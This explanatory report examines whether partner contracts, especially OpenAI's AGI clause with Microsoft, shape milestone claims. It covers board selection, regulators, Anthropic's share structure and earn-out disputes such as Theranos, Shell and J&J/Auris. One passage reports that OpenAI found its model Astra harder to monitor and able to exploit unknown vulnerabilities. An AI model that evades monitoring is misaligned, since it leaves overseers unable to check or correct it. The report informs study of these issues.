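Musk's lawsuits gave OpenAI a separate reason to be careful about what it said about AGI. From February 2024 he wanted a court to find that OpenAI already had AGI, and Brockman was one of the defendants. The jury rejected his claim in May 2026, about three weeks after the clause ended. Brockman's new freedom to talk about AGI could be due as much to the verdict as to the end of the clause, and the two events were too close together to tell which mattered more.

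The models had also improved a great deal. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 specialised chips, and Axios reports that it can work directly inside other software to lay out a circuit board or draft a tax return. It also helped to improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. Somebody with no financial interest could reasonably have withheld the AGI label from GPT-4 and given it to Astra. Brockman also pointed to ARC-AGI-3, a test that compares AI with human performance, which he said Astra had saturated. According to Information Age, the foundation that runs the test called this meaningful progress but would not call Astra AGI.

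OpenAI was also planning a stock market listing. Tech Trenches, a personal newsletter, notes that the company's latest funding round, the amended Microsoft deal and the confidential filing for a listing all came between March and June 2026, ahead of the "AGI era" launch. Its writer declines to infer a motive from these dates, which seems right. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, was less cautious and told Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. But Altman had at least as much to gain from a successful listing as Brockman did, and he had just called the term "AGI" irrelevant. Because the two contradicted each other in the same week, they don't seem to have been following a plan to talk up the shares.

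Some of the earlier movement reflects a change in mood across the industry. In early 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta were also promoting general intelligence, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said in April that AGI was three to five years away. By August, Schmidt was urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI. Goldman attributes the change largely to GPT-5, which OpenAI released that month and which many people found disappointing. None of the three men is known to have had a contract that ended at AGI. Altman became less enthusiastic about the term when they did, so what he said in the summer of 2025 needs no special explanation, although it coincided with the hardest part of the negotiations with Microsoft.

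Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, suggested another motive to Goldman. He thinks AI companies play down AGI in public to avoid regulation while still discussing it privately with investors. That motive would lead to the same public statements as a contract that penalized careless talk about AGI.

There is also very little data. It covers the end of one clause in one company's contracts. The table holds a small number of remarks, most of them included because a journalist found them striking, so it leaves out Altman's many duller remarks about AGI. A fair comparison would need every public statement by OpenAI's leaders over several years, and the same record for a developer with no AGI clause, such as Google.

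Everything in this record, from the footnote to "Welcome to the AGI era", concerns a label or a scale for applying one. None of these reports suggests that anyone at OpenAI altered a test score or a safety evaluation because of Microsoft. OpenAI rated Astra at its release as the first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety framework, which means the model may be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems unaided. It had already slowed the release to test for this. It also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than it wanted, and called this decline serious.

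## How much influence does a partner have without deciding the milestone?

In 2024 Elon Musk argued that Microsoft's influence would stop OpenAI's board from ever determining that the company had built AGI. He had little evidence beyond the names of the new directors. Musk v. Altman later made emails, text messages and depositions public, and GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents. Musk's lawyers chose exhibits that supported his case, so the exhibits probably make Microsoft look more powerful than a full record would. Even so, GeekWire's coverage contains no example of Microsoft telling OpenAI how to describe a model. Microsoft's influence appears instead in OpenAI's legal structure, its sales targets and the choice of its directors.

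### A veto over OpenAI's structure

OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary, set up in 2019, was a limited partnership, in which the limited partners supply money but don't run the business. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 lists the "Major Decisions" that Microsoft, as an investor, had the right to approve or reject. They included restructuring the company, paying its partners, and merging or dissolving it. These decisions needed the approval of a majority of the limited partners, weighted by contribution. Microsoft's $1 billion made up 85% of the total, so the other investors could not form a majority without it. Michael Wetter, a corporate development executive at Microsoft, acknowledged in court that the share had been 98% at one point, GeekWire reported.

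The memo's list doesn't include research, test results or public statements. OpenAI decided which models to build, and the nonprofit's board decided what counted as AGI. In its report of Satya Nadella's testimony, Piedmont Exedra, a Californian local news site, describes Microsoft's right a little differently, as a say in major decisions that affected how Microsoft commercialised the technology. That could give Microsoft more influence over OpenAI's products, though Nadella may have been describing the same clause.

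Wetter also testified that Microsoft had never rejected a request for approval. This is limited evidence of restraint, because if OpenAI submitted only proposals it had already settled with Microsoft, there would be no rejections however powerful the veto was. A better test is OpenAI's restructuring, the best-documented case in which the two companies wanted different things.

OpenAI announced that plan in December 2024 and completed it ten months later. Wetter confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft's approval rights covered it. Because of SoftBank's funding condition, a delay was a greater threat to OpenAI than to Microsoft. The two sides also disagreed about what OpenAI was worth. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, estimated $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, estimated $353 billion. Microsoft's returns were capped, so a lower valuation presumably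 made its claim a larger share of OpenAI's value. Each bank's estimate favored its client, though neither bank was necessarily dishonest.

Microsoft ended up with a 32.5% stake, which SoftBank's investment diluted to about 27%, and a licence that would continue after AGI. In return, it gave up some of its hold over OpenAI's cloud spending. Microsoft had no power to declare that AGI had arrived, but its right to reject, which had nothing to do with AGI and which it never had to use, helped it change what it would lose if AGI did arrive.

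### Money and sales targets

The most-cited goal inside OpenAI in 2022 was to reach $100 million in revenue, according to notes made at the time by Mira Murati, then a vice president. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said OpenAI needed to hit this target to justify the next investment, which could be as much as $10 billion. Murati testified that Altman told her the goal was important for getting Microsoft to keep investing. OpenAI expanded its sales and marketing team and its business with large companies.

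This worked much like a funding trigger, although nothing public suggests that anyone wrote it into a contract. If $100 million of sales could secure $10 billion, each dollar of sales towards the target was worth up to $100 of investment, which is a far stronger reason to sell than the revenue alone.

The account is second-hand, though, because Murati knew Microsoft's position from Altman, who may have found it useful to cite an investor when he wanted researchers to care about customers. If he reported it accurately, this is the best evidence in the trial record that a partner's condition changed what OpenAI did, in this case its priorities. A sales target also gives a company some reason to oversell its models, but GeekWire's reports contain no evidence that OpenAI did so.

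Altman sometimes pursued Microsoft's commercial interests without being pressed. While negotiating Microsoft's second investment in February 2021, he wrote that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". In January 2023 Nadella asked when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT, and Altman asked whether he had a preference. Nadella said sooner was better, and the paid version went on sale on 1 February. His answer probably made little difference, because Altman had already said he hoped to be ready by the end of January.

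### Computing power

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's merger regulator, asked both companies how much OpenAI depended on Microsoft. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) reports that Microsoft was the exclusive supplier of computing power for all of OpenAI's work, from research to products, until the companies loosened the arrangement in January 2025. Microsoft kept a right of first refusal on new capacity, and OpenAI could go to others for whatever Microsoft didn't supply. OpenAI could also build its own capacity, mainly for research and training, but its API had to stay on Azure.

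OpenAI's description of this relationship changed during the investigation. It first told the CMA that Microsoft could neither control nor materially influence it, and stressed that it alone chose which models to develop and how to divide its resources. In a later submission, it listed five critical inputs over which Microsoft had potential levers and gave examples of how Microsoft had used them. The inputs and examples are redacted in the published decision, though they are probably the most useful evidence collected on the subject.

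Both submissions suited OpenAI. Early on, it had reason to want the regulator to leave a valuable partnership alone, and later it wanted more freedom from its partner. Either account could be sincere, but a developer's claims about its independence deserve about as much caution as its claims about AGI.

Microsoft depended on OpenAI too, as Nadella acknowledged in testimony reported by GeekWire. Wetter put Microsoft's total spending related to OpenAI, including data centres and hosting, at more than $100 billion, compared with direct revenue of about $9.5 billion through March 2025. Cutting off OpenAI's computing power would have damaged Microsoft's own products. Delaying or limiting the supply would have been a much easier way to apply pressure, and harder to distinguish from ordinary supply problems.

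OpenAI's suppliers have also cared about what it said about them. In 2016 Altman told Musk that Amazon had become difficult over its contract terms, especially "marketing commits", as OpenAI prepared to move from Amazon's cloud to Microsoft's. A Microsoft presentation from that August listed a "halo effect" for Azure's new service among the benefits of winning OpenAI as a customer. Two years later Scott wrote that he would love OpenAI to promote Azure, but wasn't sure this alone was worth what OpenAI was asking. He also thought OpenAI might go back to Amazon and disparage Microsoft on the way out. In these exchanges, the suppliers wanted praise for their clouds and did not ask OpenAI to make claims about its models.

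### Choosing the people who would judge AGI

Microsoft had little warning when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. Murati, whom the board had chosen as interim chief executive, called Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before Altman was told. A partner that controlled OpenAI would surely have known earlier.

Microsoft's influence grew quickly over the next four days. By Saturday evening its lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and his colleagues. Nadella later confirmed that absorbing the team would have cost roughly $25 billion, mostly to match the pay and shares OpenAI had promised its staff. A large majority of OpenAI's employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned, and Microsoft said publicly it would hire any of them.

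Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, was one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman. He testified that he reversed his position because he feared the instability would destroy the company. The board could still legally refuse to reinstate Altman, but Microsoft's offer had made it possible for the staff to leave together.

On 21 November Altman discussed candidates for a new board with Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Nadella's testimony brought out the names, which GeekWire published:

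- Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, drew a "strong, strong no" from Scott, and Nadella objected to her too. She did not join the board.
- Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, was Scott's own suggestion until Nadella pointed out the Amazon connection.
- Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, was Nadella's suggestion. She later joined the board.
- Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, worried Smith, who called him "mercurial" and too risky. Summers joined anyway and stayed until November 2025.

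The executives also praised or proposed about ten other people, none of whom is on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit today, so Microsoft evidently could not dictate who joined. Its objections may have kept Greene and Gordon out, but it is unclear whether either would have joined without those objections.

Nadella testified that he objected to Greene and Gordon because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He also said that Altman and other insiders had started the discussions, and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Wetter described Microsoft's position as "zero voting rights". Both were right legally. But when Altman asked Microsoft's executives whether they could live with the proposed board, most of OpenAI's staff were prepared to work for Microsoft, so the outgoing directors would have found it hard to insist on a settlement that Microsoft opposed.

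Under OpenAI's published explanation of the AGI clause, this board would decide when Microsoft's licence stopped covering a new system. Microsoft therefore helped to screen people who might rule against it. The messages that GeekWire reports are about competitors and temperament, and nobody in them mentions the contract or asks what a candidate thinks about AGI. That counts against Musk's theory that Microsoft wanted directors who would delay declaring AGI.

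His other complaint, that the new directors lacked the expertise to recognise AGI, is better supported. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of Nadella's suggestions had a background in safety, Nadella said he didn't think safety was the problem and that he wanted directors mature enough to keep OpenAI from blowing up. A board chosen mainly for steadiness would have had to rely on OpenAI's managers to tell it what a model could do. OpenAI added some of this expertise in 2024 when it appointed Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, to the board.

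For more than three years, Microsoft could have influenced the AGI decision more directly by appointing a director to the nonprofit board that would make it. The CMA found that the 2019 and 2021 agreements gave Microsoft this right, which it never used, and that the 2023 agreements dropped it. Microsoft's inaction fits the reports that its executives did not take the clause seriously at the time.

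*Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (Axios, 2024) reports that Microsoft pushed for an observer's seat after Altman's dismissal, which would let it follow the board's discussions without a vote. Microsoft obtained the right to a seat in December 2023 and gave up the seat in July 2024, saying that it had seen significant progress and no longer needed it. The CMA had opened its investigation within weeks of the crisis, and keeping the seat would not have helped Microsoft argue that it had no control over OpenAI.

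The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never decided whether Microsoft had aided a breach of trust (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, 2026).

### OpenAI's nonprofit and the attorneys general

OpenAI's main protection against its investors was supposed to be its nonprofit, which controlled the for-profit company and appointed its leadership. Limits on investors' returns were also meant to help, but in 2019 Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and doubted that it constrained anyone much. In November 2023, the nonprofit used its strongest power, dismissing the chief executive, and had to undo the decision within five days.

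The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could both have challenged the 2025 restructuring, because they protect charitable assets in their states. They let it go ahead on conditions. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, set out these among others:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the new public benefit corporation and can remove them.
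- On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's safety and security committee can require changes and even halt the release of a model that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.
- The committee's chair, Kolter, may not sit on the company's board, but can observe its meetings and receive its information.

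California's agreement covered similar ground, and OpenAI also promised to stay in the state.

These conditions give the Foundation more authority than its shareholding would. It still controls the board because it chooses the directors, although GeekWire described it as a minority shareholder in a company it "had once controlled". Nadella acknowledged at trial that Microsoft holds a larger stake than the Foundation, but that matters less than it would in an ordinary company because of the Foundation's control over the board.

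The protection has gaps for milestones, though. It is unclear whether a declaration of AGI would count as a safety question. If it didn't, directors could weigh what shareholders would gain from the declaration. The safety committee can stop a dangerous release, but the conditions don't require it to check whether the company describes a model accurately or has met a contractual test.

The Foundation also has its own financial interest. During the trial, OpenAI's lawyers valued its stake at roughly $200 billion, so a claim that raises OpenAI's valuation enriches the body that oversees it. Most of the Foundation's directors may also sit on the company's board, and Altman is on both. Nadella said he didn't know of any full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026. Without a substantial staff, the Foundation would have to get much of its information from the company it is supposed to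 supervise.

### Anthropic's partners have shares without votes

Anthropic keeps its partners further from formal power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of share, which separate money from votes.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects and removes a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders together hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. Neither the Trust's shares nor the founders' share has any economic value. Public investors get one vote for each share. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which have the same economic rights as public shares but no votes, except where the law requires them. Class N shares generally gain votes only when their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

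Amazon was due to own 14.7% of Anthropic after the listing and Google 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Amazon would have 23.8% if it converted all its notes into shares, but it "has elected not to waive" a limit on its ownership. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) gives the limits as 12% for Amazon and 14.99% for Google. Amazon's limit presumably counts shares more narrowly, since 12% is less than its 14.7% stake. Google's terms seem stable, since Siegler quotes an earlier New York Times report on court documents that put its limit at 15% and said it had no votes, board seats or observer rights.

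| Channel of influence | Microsoft at OpenAI | Amazon and Google at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | About 27% | 14.7% and 13.7% after the listing |
| Votes | Approval of "Major Decisions" from 2019 | None, except where the law requires |
| Board | Right to appoint a nonprofit director until 2023, unused; observer from December 2023 to July 2024 | No seat or observer for Google, by the earlier court filings |
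| Computing power | Exclusive supplier until January 2025 | Two of several suppliers, with large long-term contracts |
| Staff inside the developer | Up to 20, with provision for more | Not public |

The last row refers to Microsoft's right, according to Piedmont Exedra, to place 20 full-time employees at OpenAI, and in future one for every ten OpenAI employees. At a company of 5,000 people, that would be 500. Those employees would make it harder for OpenAI to mislead Microsoft about a model, and would also give Microsoft many informal ways to make its preferences known.

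Anthropic's partners still have commercial weight. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic has committed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud and $110 billion on Amazon's, whether or not it uses the capacity. That is more than six times its revenue over the year to September 2026. But Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Microsoft could apparently steer OpenAI in 2022 by withholding the next few billion dollars, but a partner would struggle to do the same to Anthropic. Slow delivery of chips would be a more serious threat.

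Amazon and Google may not need to exert pressure if they want the same thing as Anthropic. At the amended prospectus's price range of $70 to $78 a share, Amazon's stake was worth $135 billion to $150 billion, and each dollar added to the share price raised its value by about $1.9 billion. Both partners also resell Claude, so they benefit from flattering claims about it much as Anthropic does. Taking away their votes doesn't make them more likely to challenge exaggerated claims.

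According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the Trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive and has to act through the directors it elects. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and the founders will largely run the company for as long as enough of them stay. He also thinks the Trust looks like a good corporate governance body but not an AI safety body. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic is using an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominations and governance committee.

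This structure protects Anthropic's judgement from Amazon and Google better than OpenAI's early structure protected OpenAI's judgement from Microsoft. It offers much less protection against the founders' optimism or their interest in a high share price. The trustees could object to a misleading claim by replacing directors, but that is a drastic remedy for exaggeration in a product announcement.

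### What the regulators looked for

FTC staff reported in January 2025 that the three partnerships they studied gave the cloud companies consultation, control and exclusivity rights "to varying degrees". In some cases these included board seats or consultation rights that could let the cloud company influence the developer. The staff also found that a developer might have trouble leaving, partly because of its contractual commitments and the technical work of moving its models to another cloud. They did not rule out the cloud companies one day buying the developers outright.

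To protect trade secrets, the staff combined or anonymised much of what they had learned, so readers often can't tell which partner holds which right. They also stated that the report did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, said that such partnerships could lock developers in and deprive start-ups of important inputs. Ferguson (2025) dissented in part from the report in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, which Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined.

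The CMA had a narrower legal question. The law firm Macfarlanes explains in its analysis of the case that UK merger law recognises three levels of control. From lowest to highest, they are material influence over a company's policy, the practical ability to control that policy, and legal control. A regulator can review a deal when a buyer reaches one of these levels for the first time or moves up to a higher one.

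Microsoft accepted that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. Too much time had passed for the CMA to review that step, so it had to decide whether Microsoft had since gained control, particularly in November 2023. Control means being able to determine a company's policy, not just affect or veto it. In March 2025, after fifteen months, the CMA decided that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" but not control. It gave weight to recent changes that had made OpenAI less reliant on Microsoft's computing power.

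With this decision, the CMA closed the case for lack of jurisdiction, and it said that it had not found the partnership to be free of competition concerns. Because the CMA found strong influence but still closed the case, its decision proves neither OpenAI's independence nor Microsoft's control.

Neither regulator set out to determine whether OpenAI or Anthropic described its models accurately. The CMA was concerned that Microsoft might restrict its rivals' access to OpenAI's models, and it uses "policy" to cover a company's strategy and behaviour in the market. A developer free of outside influence can still exaggerate, and Google DeepMind, which a larger company owns outright, published a strict account of its models with its AGI scale. Even if the CMA had found that Microsoft controlled OpenAI, it would next have asked whether this reduced competition in the UK. The accuracy of a developer's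 claims falls mainly under consumer-protection and securities law.

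## What happened in other industries when payments hung on milestone claims?

Courts and regulators have used subpoenas and sworn testimony to examine milestone claims in other industries, far more closely than anyone has examined OpenAI's. In two well-documented cases, the blood-testing company Theranos and the oil company Shell overstated technical claims from which they or their managers stood to gain. In two others, Johnson & Johnson and Bristol Myers Squibb each bought a company and promised its former shareholders more money if its products reached certain milestones. The buyers did not pay, and the shareholders blamed them.

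Lawsuits usually follow bad outcomes, so these cases can show how milestone payments go wrong but are weak evidence of how often they do. Statistics from drug research give a better idea of how far money shifts claims in ordinary circumstances.

### Theranos and Walgreens

Theranos, which Elizabeth Holmes founded in 2003, said it could run a wide range of laboratory tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. Walgreens, the American pharmacy chain, wanted to offer the tests in its stores. It lent Theranos $40 million, convertible into shares, and paid another $100 million as an "innovation fee".

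Walgreens did not wait for a regulator to approve the Theranos device, so in practice its payments depended on its own belief that the technology worked. According to *Bad Blood* (2018), by John Carreyrou, the reporter who exposed Theranos, Walgreens asked scientists at Johns Hopkins University to review the technology. They thought it sound, but they worked from data Theranos had supplied and had no device to test. Walgreens also hired a laboratory consultant, who repeatedly asked for a proper comparison with ordinary lab results and didn't get one. Executives went ahead partly because they feared that CVS, their main competitor, would take the deal instead.

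The first Theranos centre in a Walgreens store opened in September 2013. According to the SEC's March 2018 complaint, Theranos offered more than 200 tests and ran only about 12 of them on its own analyser. It ran the others on other manufacturers' machines, some of them modified by Theranos, or sent them to outside laboratories. At her trial in 2021, Holmes admitted adding drug companies' logos to reports that went to Walgreens, which made Theranos's own work look as if those companies had endorsed it.

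Walgreens ended its partnership with Theranos in 2016 and sued for $140 million. The two companies settled the following year, reportedly for less than $30 million. In January 2022 a jury convicted Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes of defrauding investors, but acquitted her on the charges concerning patients.

The Theranos case involved fraud, which most milestone disputes don't, so the more useful part of it is how Walgreens behaved. Walgreens had $140 million at stake and was entitled to ask questions, but it relied on Theranos's evidence because it badly wanted the deal to be real.

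### Shell's proved reserves

Shell's staff read the SEC's definition of proved reserves too generously, and the company overstated its reserves for years. Proved reserves are the oil and gas that a company can be reasonably certain of recovering under existing conditions, and investors use the figure to value the company. Shell's own staff decided which fields met the definition.

In January 2004 Shell cut its proved reserves by 3.9 billion barrels, or about a fifth. According to the SEC's settlement that August, Shell had overstated its proved reserves at the end of 2002 by 4.47 billion barrels, or 23%. Shell had also reported that it found roughly as much oil and gas as it produced between 1998 and 2002, but the settlement put the figure at 80% of production.

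Shell's internal check on its reserves figures was weak. The auditor was a retired Shell engineer who worked part-time, with almost no staff, and reported to the managers whose figures he reviewed. Some of those managers knew there was a problem. In November 2003 the head of exploration and production, Walter van de Vijver, wrote to Shell's chairman, Philip Watts, that he was "sick and tired about lying" about the reserves.

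The people making these judgements had at least one financial interest in them, because Shell counted additions to reserves in the scorecards that helped to set bonuses in its exploration and production business. Reserves were only one item among several on the scorecards, so bonuses alone are unlikely to explain the overstatement. Watts and his colleagues were also under pressure from investors who compared Shell's reserves with those of Exxon and BP.

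Nigeria offered a more direct payment. Under a 1991 agreement with the oil companies, the government gave a "reserves addition bonus", tax relief worth between 10 and 50 US cents a barrel, to a company that added more to its reserves in a year than it produced. Shell had booked a great deal of Nigerian oil that it could not expect to produce before its licences expired, and Nigeria accounted for a large part of the restatement. But the SEC's case was about what Shell told investors, and it did not establish how much, if anything, Shell earned from Nigeria on the wrongly booked barrels. The tax rules also did not have to use the SEC's definition of reserves, so barrels that broke the SEC's rules could still have qualified for the bonus.

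Shell paid $120 million to the SEC, without admitting or denying its findings, and £17 million to the UK's financial regulator. Watts and van de Vijver lost their jobs in March 2004.

### Johnson & Johnson and the surgical robot

Earn-outs can create the opposite incentive, to miss milestones, because the buyer owes the extra money if they are met and also runs the business after the sale.

In February 2019 Johnson & Johnson agreed to buy Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, for $3.4 billion in cash plus up to $2.35 billion more if milestones were met. The trial judge's opinion, *Fortis Advisors LLC v. Johnson & Johnson* (Will, 2024), lists ten milestones. Two were sales targets worth $500 million each. The other eight, worth $1.35 billion together, required clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for particular kinds of surgery. The largest of these eight would pay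 $400 million if iPlatform, a robot for abdominal surgery, was cleared for one upper and one lower abdominal procedure by the end of 2021.

Auris was wary because Johnson & Johnson was developing a competing robot, Verb, which had fallen about two years behind schedule. Auris therefore insisted that Johnson & Johnson promise to put as much effort into the milestones as it put into its own "priority" devices, and not to let the cost of the earn-out affect its decisions.

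Four days after the deal closed, a Johnson & Johnson executive drafted a plan to compare the iPlatform and Verb robots. Surgeons performed seven demanding operations on each. According to the appeal court in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (LeGrow, 2026), Auris pulled more than 80 people off the development plan to get a prototype that was a few months old ready for the comparison. After iPlatform won, Johnson & Johnson moved more than 200 Verb employees onto the iPlatform team and began merging the two machines, although its own forecast showed that this would cause a one-year delay.

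The chief executive, Alex Gorsky, asked why the combined project was valued lower than the two robots separately. Ashley McEvoy, who ran the medical devices business, answered that the comparison improved "when you consider what will also happen with contingent payment", meaning the earn-out. Gorsky approved merging the robots. Will found that Johnson & Johnson had broken both promises.

An FDA decision then gave Johnson & Johnson a reason to stop pursuing the milestones. The contract required 510(k) clearance, which is for devices that closely resemble one already on the market. In August 2019 the FDA said that new surgical robots could no longer use it and might instead need De Novo review, a route for novel devices of low to moderate risk. The company's regulatory staff expected no significant difference in timing. But in April 2020 the company cited the decision when it wrote the value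 of the milestones down to zero and recorded a gain of $983.6 million. It shelved iPlatform in 2021 and never paid any of the $2.35 billion.

The write-down is the clearest example in these cases of a payer profiting from pessimism about a technical milestone. Will called the FDA explanation a pretext.

Before the sale, Johnson & Johnson had overstated the certainty of a $100 million milestone, which depended on a lung treatment that used its own catheter. In a call on 24 January 2019, Gorsky told Auris's founder, Frederic Moll, that the milestone was so certain that the company regarded the money as "effective 'up front'" payment. Seven weeks earlier a patient in a study of the catheter had died, and the FDA had since inspected the company over the study. Johnson & Johnson's deal team knew about the death ten days before the call. Moll found out after the deal had closed. Some of the team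 still believed that the deadline was achievable, but the court held that Gorsky's statement was fraudulent because it persuaded Auris to accept a risky promise in place of cash.

A buyer can pay less up front by making milestones sound easy, but after signing it gains if they prove hard to meet. Johnson & Johnson presented milestones as easy and then as hard within about 15 months.

### What the court awarded

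Will valued the missed iPlatform payments at what they were worth when the two companies signed, using the companies' own estimates of the odds. They had given the $400 million milestone a 75% chance, which made it worth $300 million. They had given the other five, which together would have paid $750 million, an 80% chance, which made them worth $600 million. She awarded that $900 million, about $61 million more for the fraud, and interest, which took the judgment past $1 billion.

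In January 2026 Delaware's Supreme Court removed the $300 million. The contract repeatedly named 510(k) clearance, and the FDA had announced before the signing that it might change the process. LeGrow wrote that the two companies could have bargained over that risk, so a court should not later add a duty to pursue a different approval. Johnson & Johnson still owed its best "priority" effort on the later milestones, because a robot approved through De Novo review could have served as the basis for later 510(k) applications. The final judgment was about $811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented the former shareholders. Roughly $150 million of that is presumably interest.

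Auris had also complained that Johnson & Johnson promised enormous resources and a "light touch" after the takeover, but Will dismissed those promises as too vague and aspirational to count as fraud. She found the company liable for fraud over its statements about one specific milestone because it had withheld a fact relevant to that milestone.

The wording of the promise affects what a seller must prove. *Earnouts*, a comparison of recent cases by the law firm Hughes Hubbard, describes a similar claim against Medtronic by the former shareholders of Companion, which Medtronic had bought. The claim failed because the shareholders could not show that Medtronic had acted with the primary purpose of frustrating the milestones, and Medtronic had treated Companion's products like its other assets. If Auris had accepted that test, it would have had to prove what Johnson & Johnson's executives intended.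 Because it had negotiated a standard of effort, it could instead compare Johnson & Johnson's treatment of iPlatform with its treatment of Velys, the orthopaedic robot that both sides regarded as Johnson & Johnson's one true priority device.

### A right that lapsed by 36 days

The Bristol Myers Squibb case was about timing. Bristol Myers bought another drug company, Celgene, for $74 billion in 2019. For each Celgene share, shareholders received cash, Bristol Myers stock, and a "contingent value right." pharmaphorum's *BMS/Celgene merger payout evaporates as CVR deadline passes* explains that companies use such rights when they can't agree on what an asset is worth.

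Each right would pay $9 if the FDA approved three Celgene drugs, each by its own deadline. If Bristol Myers missed any deadline, it would owe nothing and the agreement would end (*UMB Bank v. Bristol-Myers*, Second Circuit, 2026). The company had promised to use "diligent efforts" to get the approvals.

The FDA approved the first drug in time. It approved the second, a lymphoma treatment called liso-cel, on 5 February 2021, 36 days after the deadline of 31 December 2020. The missed deadline terminated the rights and cancelled a payment of about $6.4 billion. The FDA approved the third drug in March, a few days before its own deadline, but by then the rights had already stopped trading on the New York Stock Exchange.

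The trustee for the former shareholders, UMB Bank, sued in June 2021. According to BioPharma Dive, it alleged that Bristol Myers had left necessary information out of its application and prepared badly for inspections at two manufacturing sites. UMB said a major amendment to the application had delayed the process by at least three months, and problems that inspectors found at the sites had added several more. Fierce Pharma's *As expected, former Celgene shareholders sue Bristol Myers Squibb for $6.4B* reported that the FDA had originally aimed to decide by August 2020, more than four months before the deadline.

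Bristol Myers could also cite the pandemic, which restricted travel in 2020, as an explanation. That November, the company announced that the FDA had been unable to inspect a factory in Texas.

The money alone gives grounds for suspicion. Launching a drug that would sell $1 billion a year 36 days late costs the company about $100 million in sales, most of which it may recover later, and in this case the delay saved $6.4 billion. A company in that position could cause a delay without sabotage, by answering the regulator's questions at a normal pace or leaving its best inspection specialists on another project. Honest applications are also commonly late in this way, so we can't tell from the size of the incentive what happened here.

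No court has yet decided whether Bristol Myers was diligent. The district court dismissed the case in September 2024 because UMB had not been properly appointed as trustee, an argument Bristol Myers first raised nearly two and a half years into the litigation. UMB filed a second suit. In December 2025 the judge let it proceed, including a claim about the delisting of the rights, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bristol-Myers to Face $6.7 Billion Celgene Deal Payout Suit* (2025). The Second Circuit revived the original suit in August 2026, more than five years after it began.

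### What a regulator's approval settles

Nobody in the Auris or Celgene litigation disputed what the FDA had decided. The FDA's approvals are public and dated, it has no stake in the earn-out, and it has its own reasons to get the answer right. In the Theranos and Shell cases, by contrast, the parties were still arguing about the underlying fact, or hiding it, years after the money was paid.

| Case | Who judged the milestone | What remained open afterwards |
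|---|---|---|
| Theranos | Walgreens, mostly from Theranos's evidence | Whether the device worked at all |
| Shell | Shell's own staff | Whether the oil met the definition |
| Auris | The FDA for eight milestones, sales figures for two | Whether Johnson & Johnson had tried, and whether another kind of approval counted |
| Celgene | The FDA | Whether Bristol Myers had caused the delay |

Disputes that remain after an outside decision are about how the company behaved. A regulator rules on the application it receives and has no reason to ask whether the company could have sent a better one six months earlier. Someone else has to reconstruct what a diligent company would have done. In the Auris case, the parties produced more than 1.5 million documents and took 78 days of depositions, and the court heard from 32 witnesses at trial.

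When the FDA closed the 510(k) route to new robots, a $400 million milestone could no longer be reached in the way the contract described, however good the robot was. *Earnout Lessons from Del. Supreme Court Decision in J&J v. Fortis Advisors* (2026), which passes on drafting advice from the law firm Fried Frank, recommends that contracts say what happens if a regulator replaces or modifies the approval they name.

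Deadlines add a further problem because even a short delay can forfeit the whole payment. If the Celgene right had paid a little less for each week of delay, five weeks would have cost the shareholders a small part of their $9 rather than all of it. This would also have reduced the incentive to be slow. The companies presumably wanted a definite end date, and shareholders may have thought the deadlines generous when they voted for the deal.

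### What drug trials show in bulk

Unlike lawsuits, drug research provides thousands of studies with similar methods and different funders. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined the results of 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies paid for in other ways. The review is part of the Cochrane collection, which sets strict rules for finding and weighing evidence.

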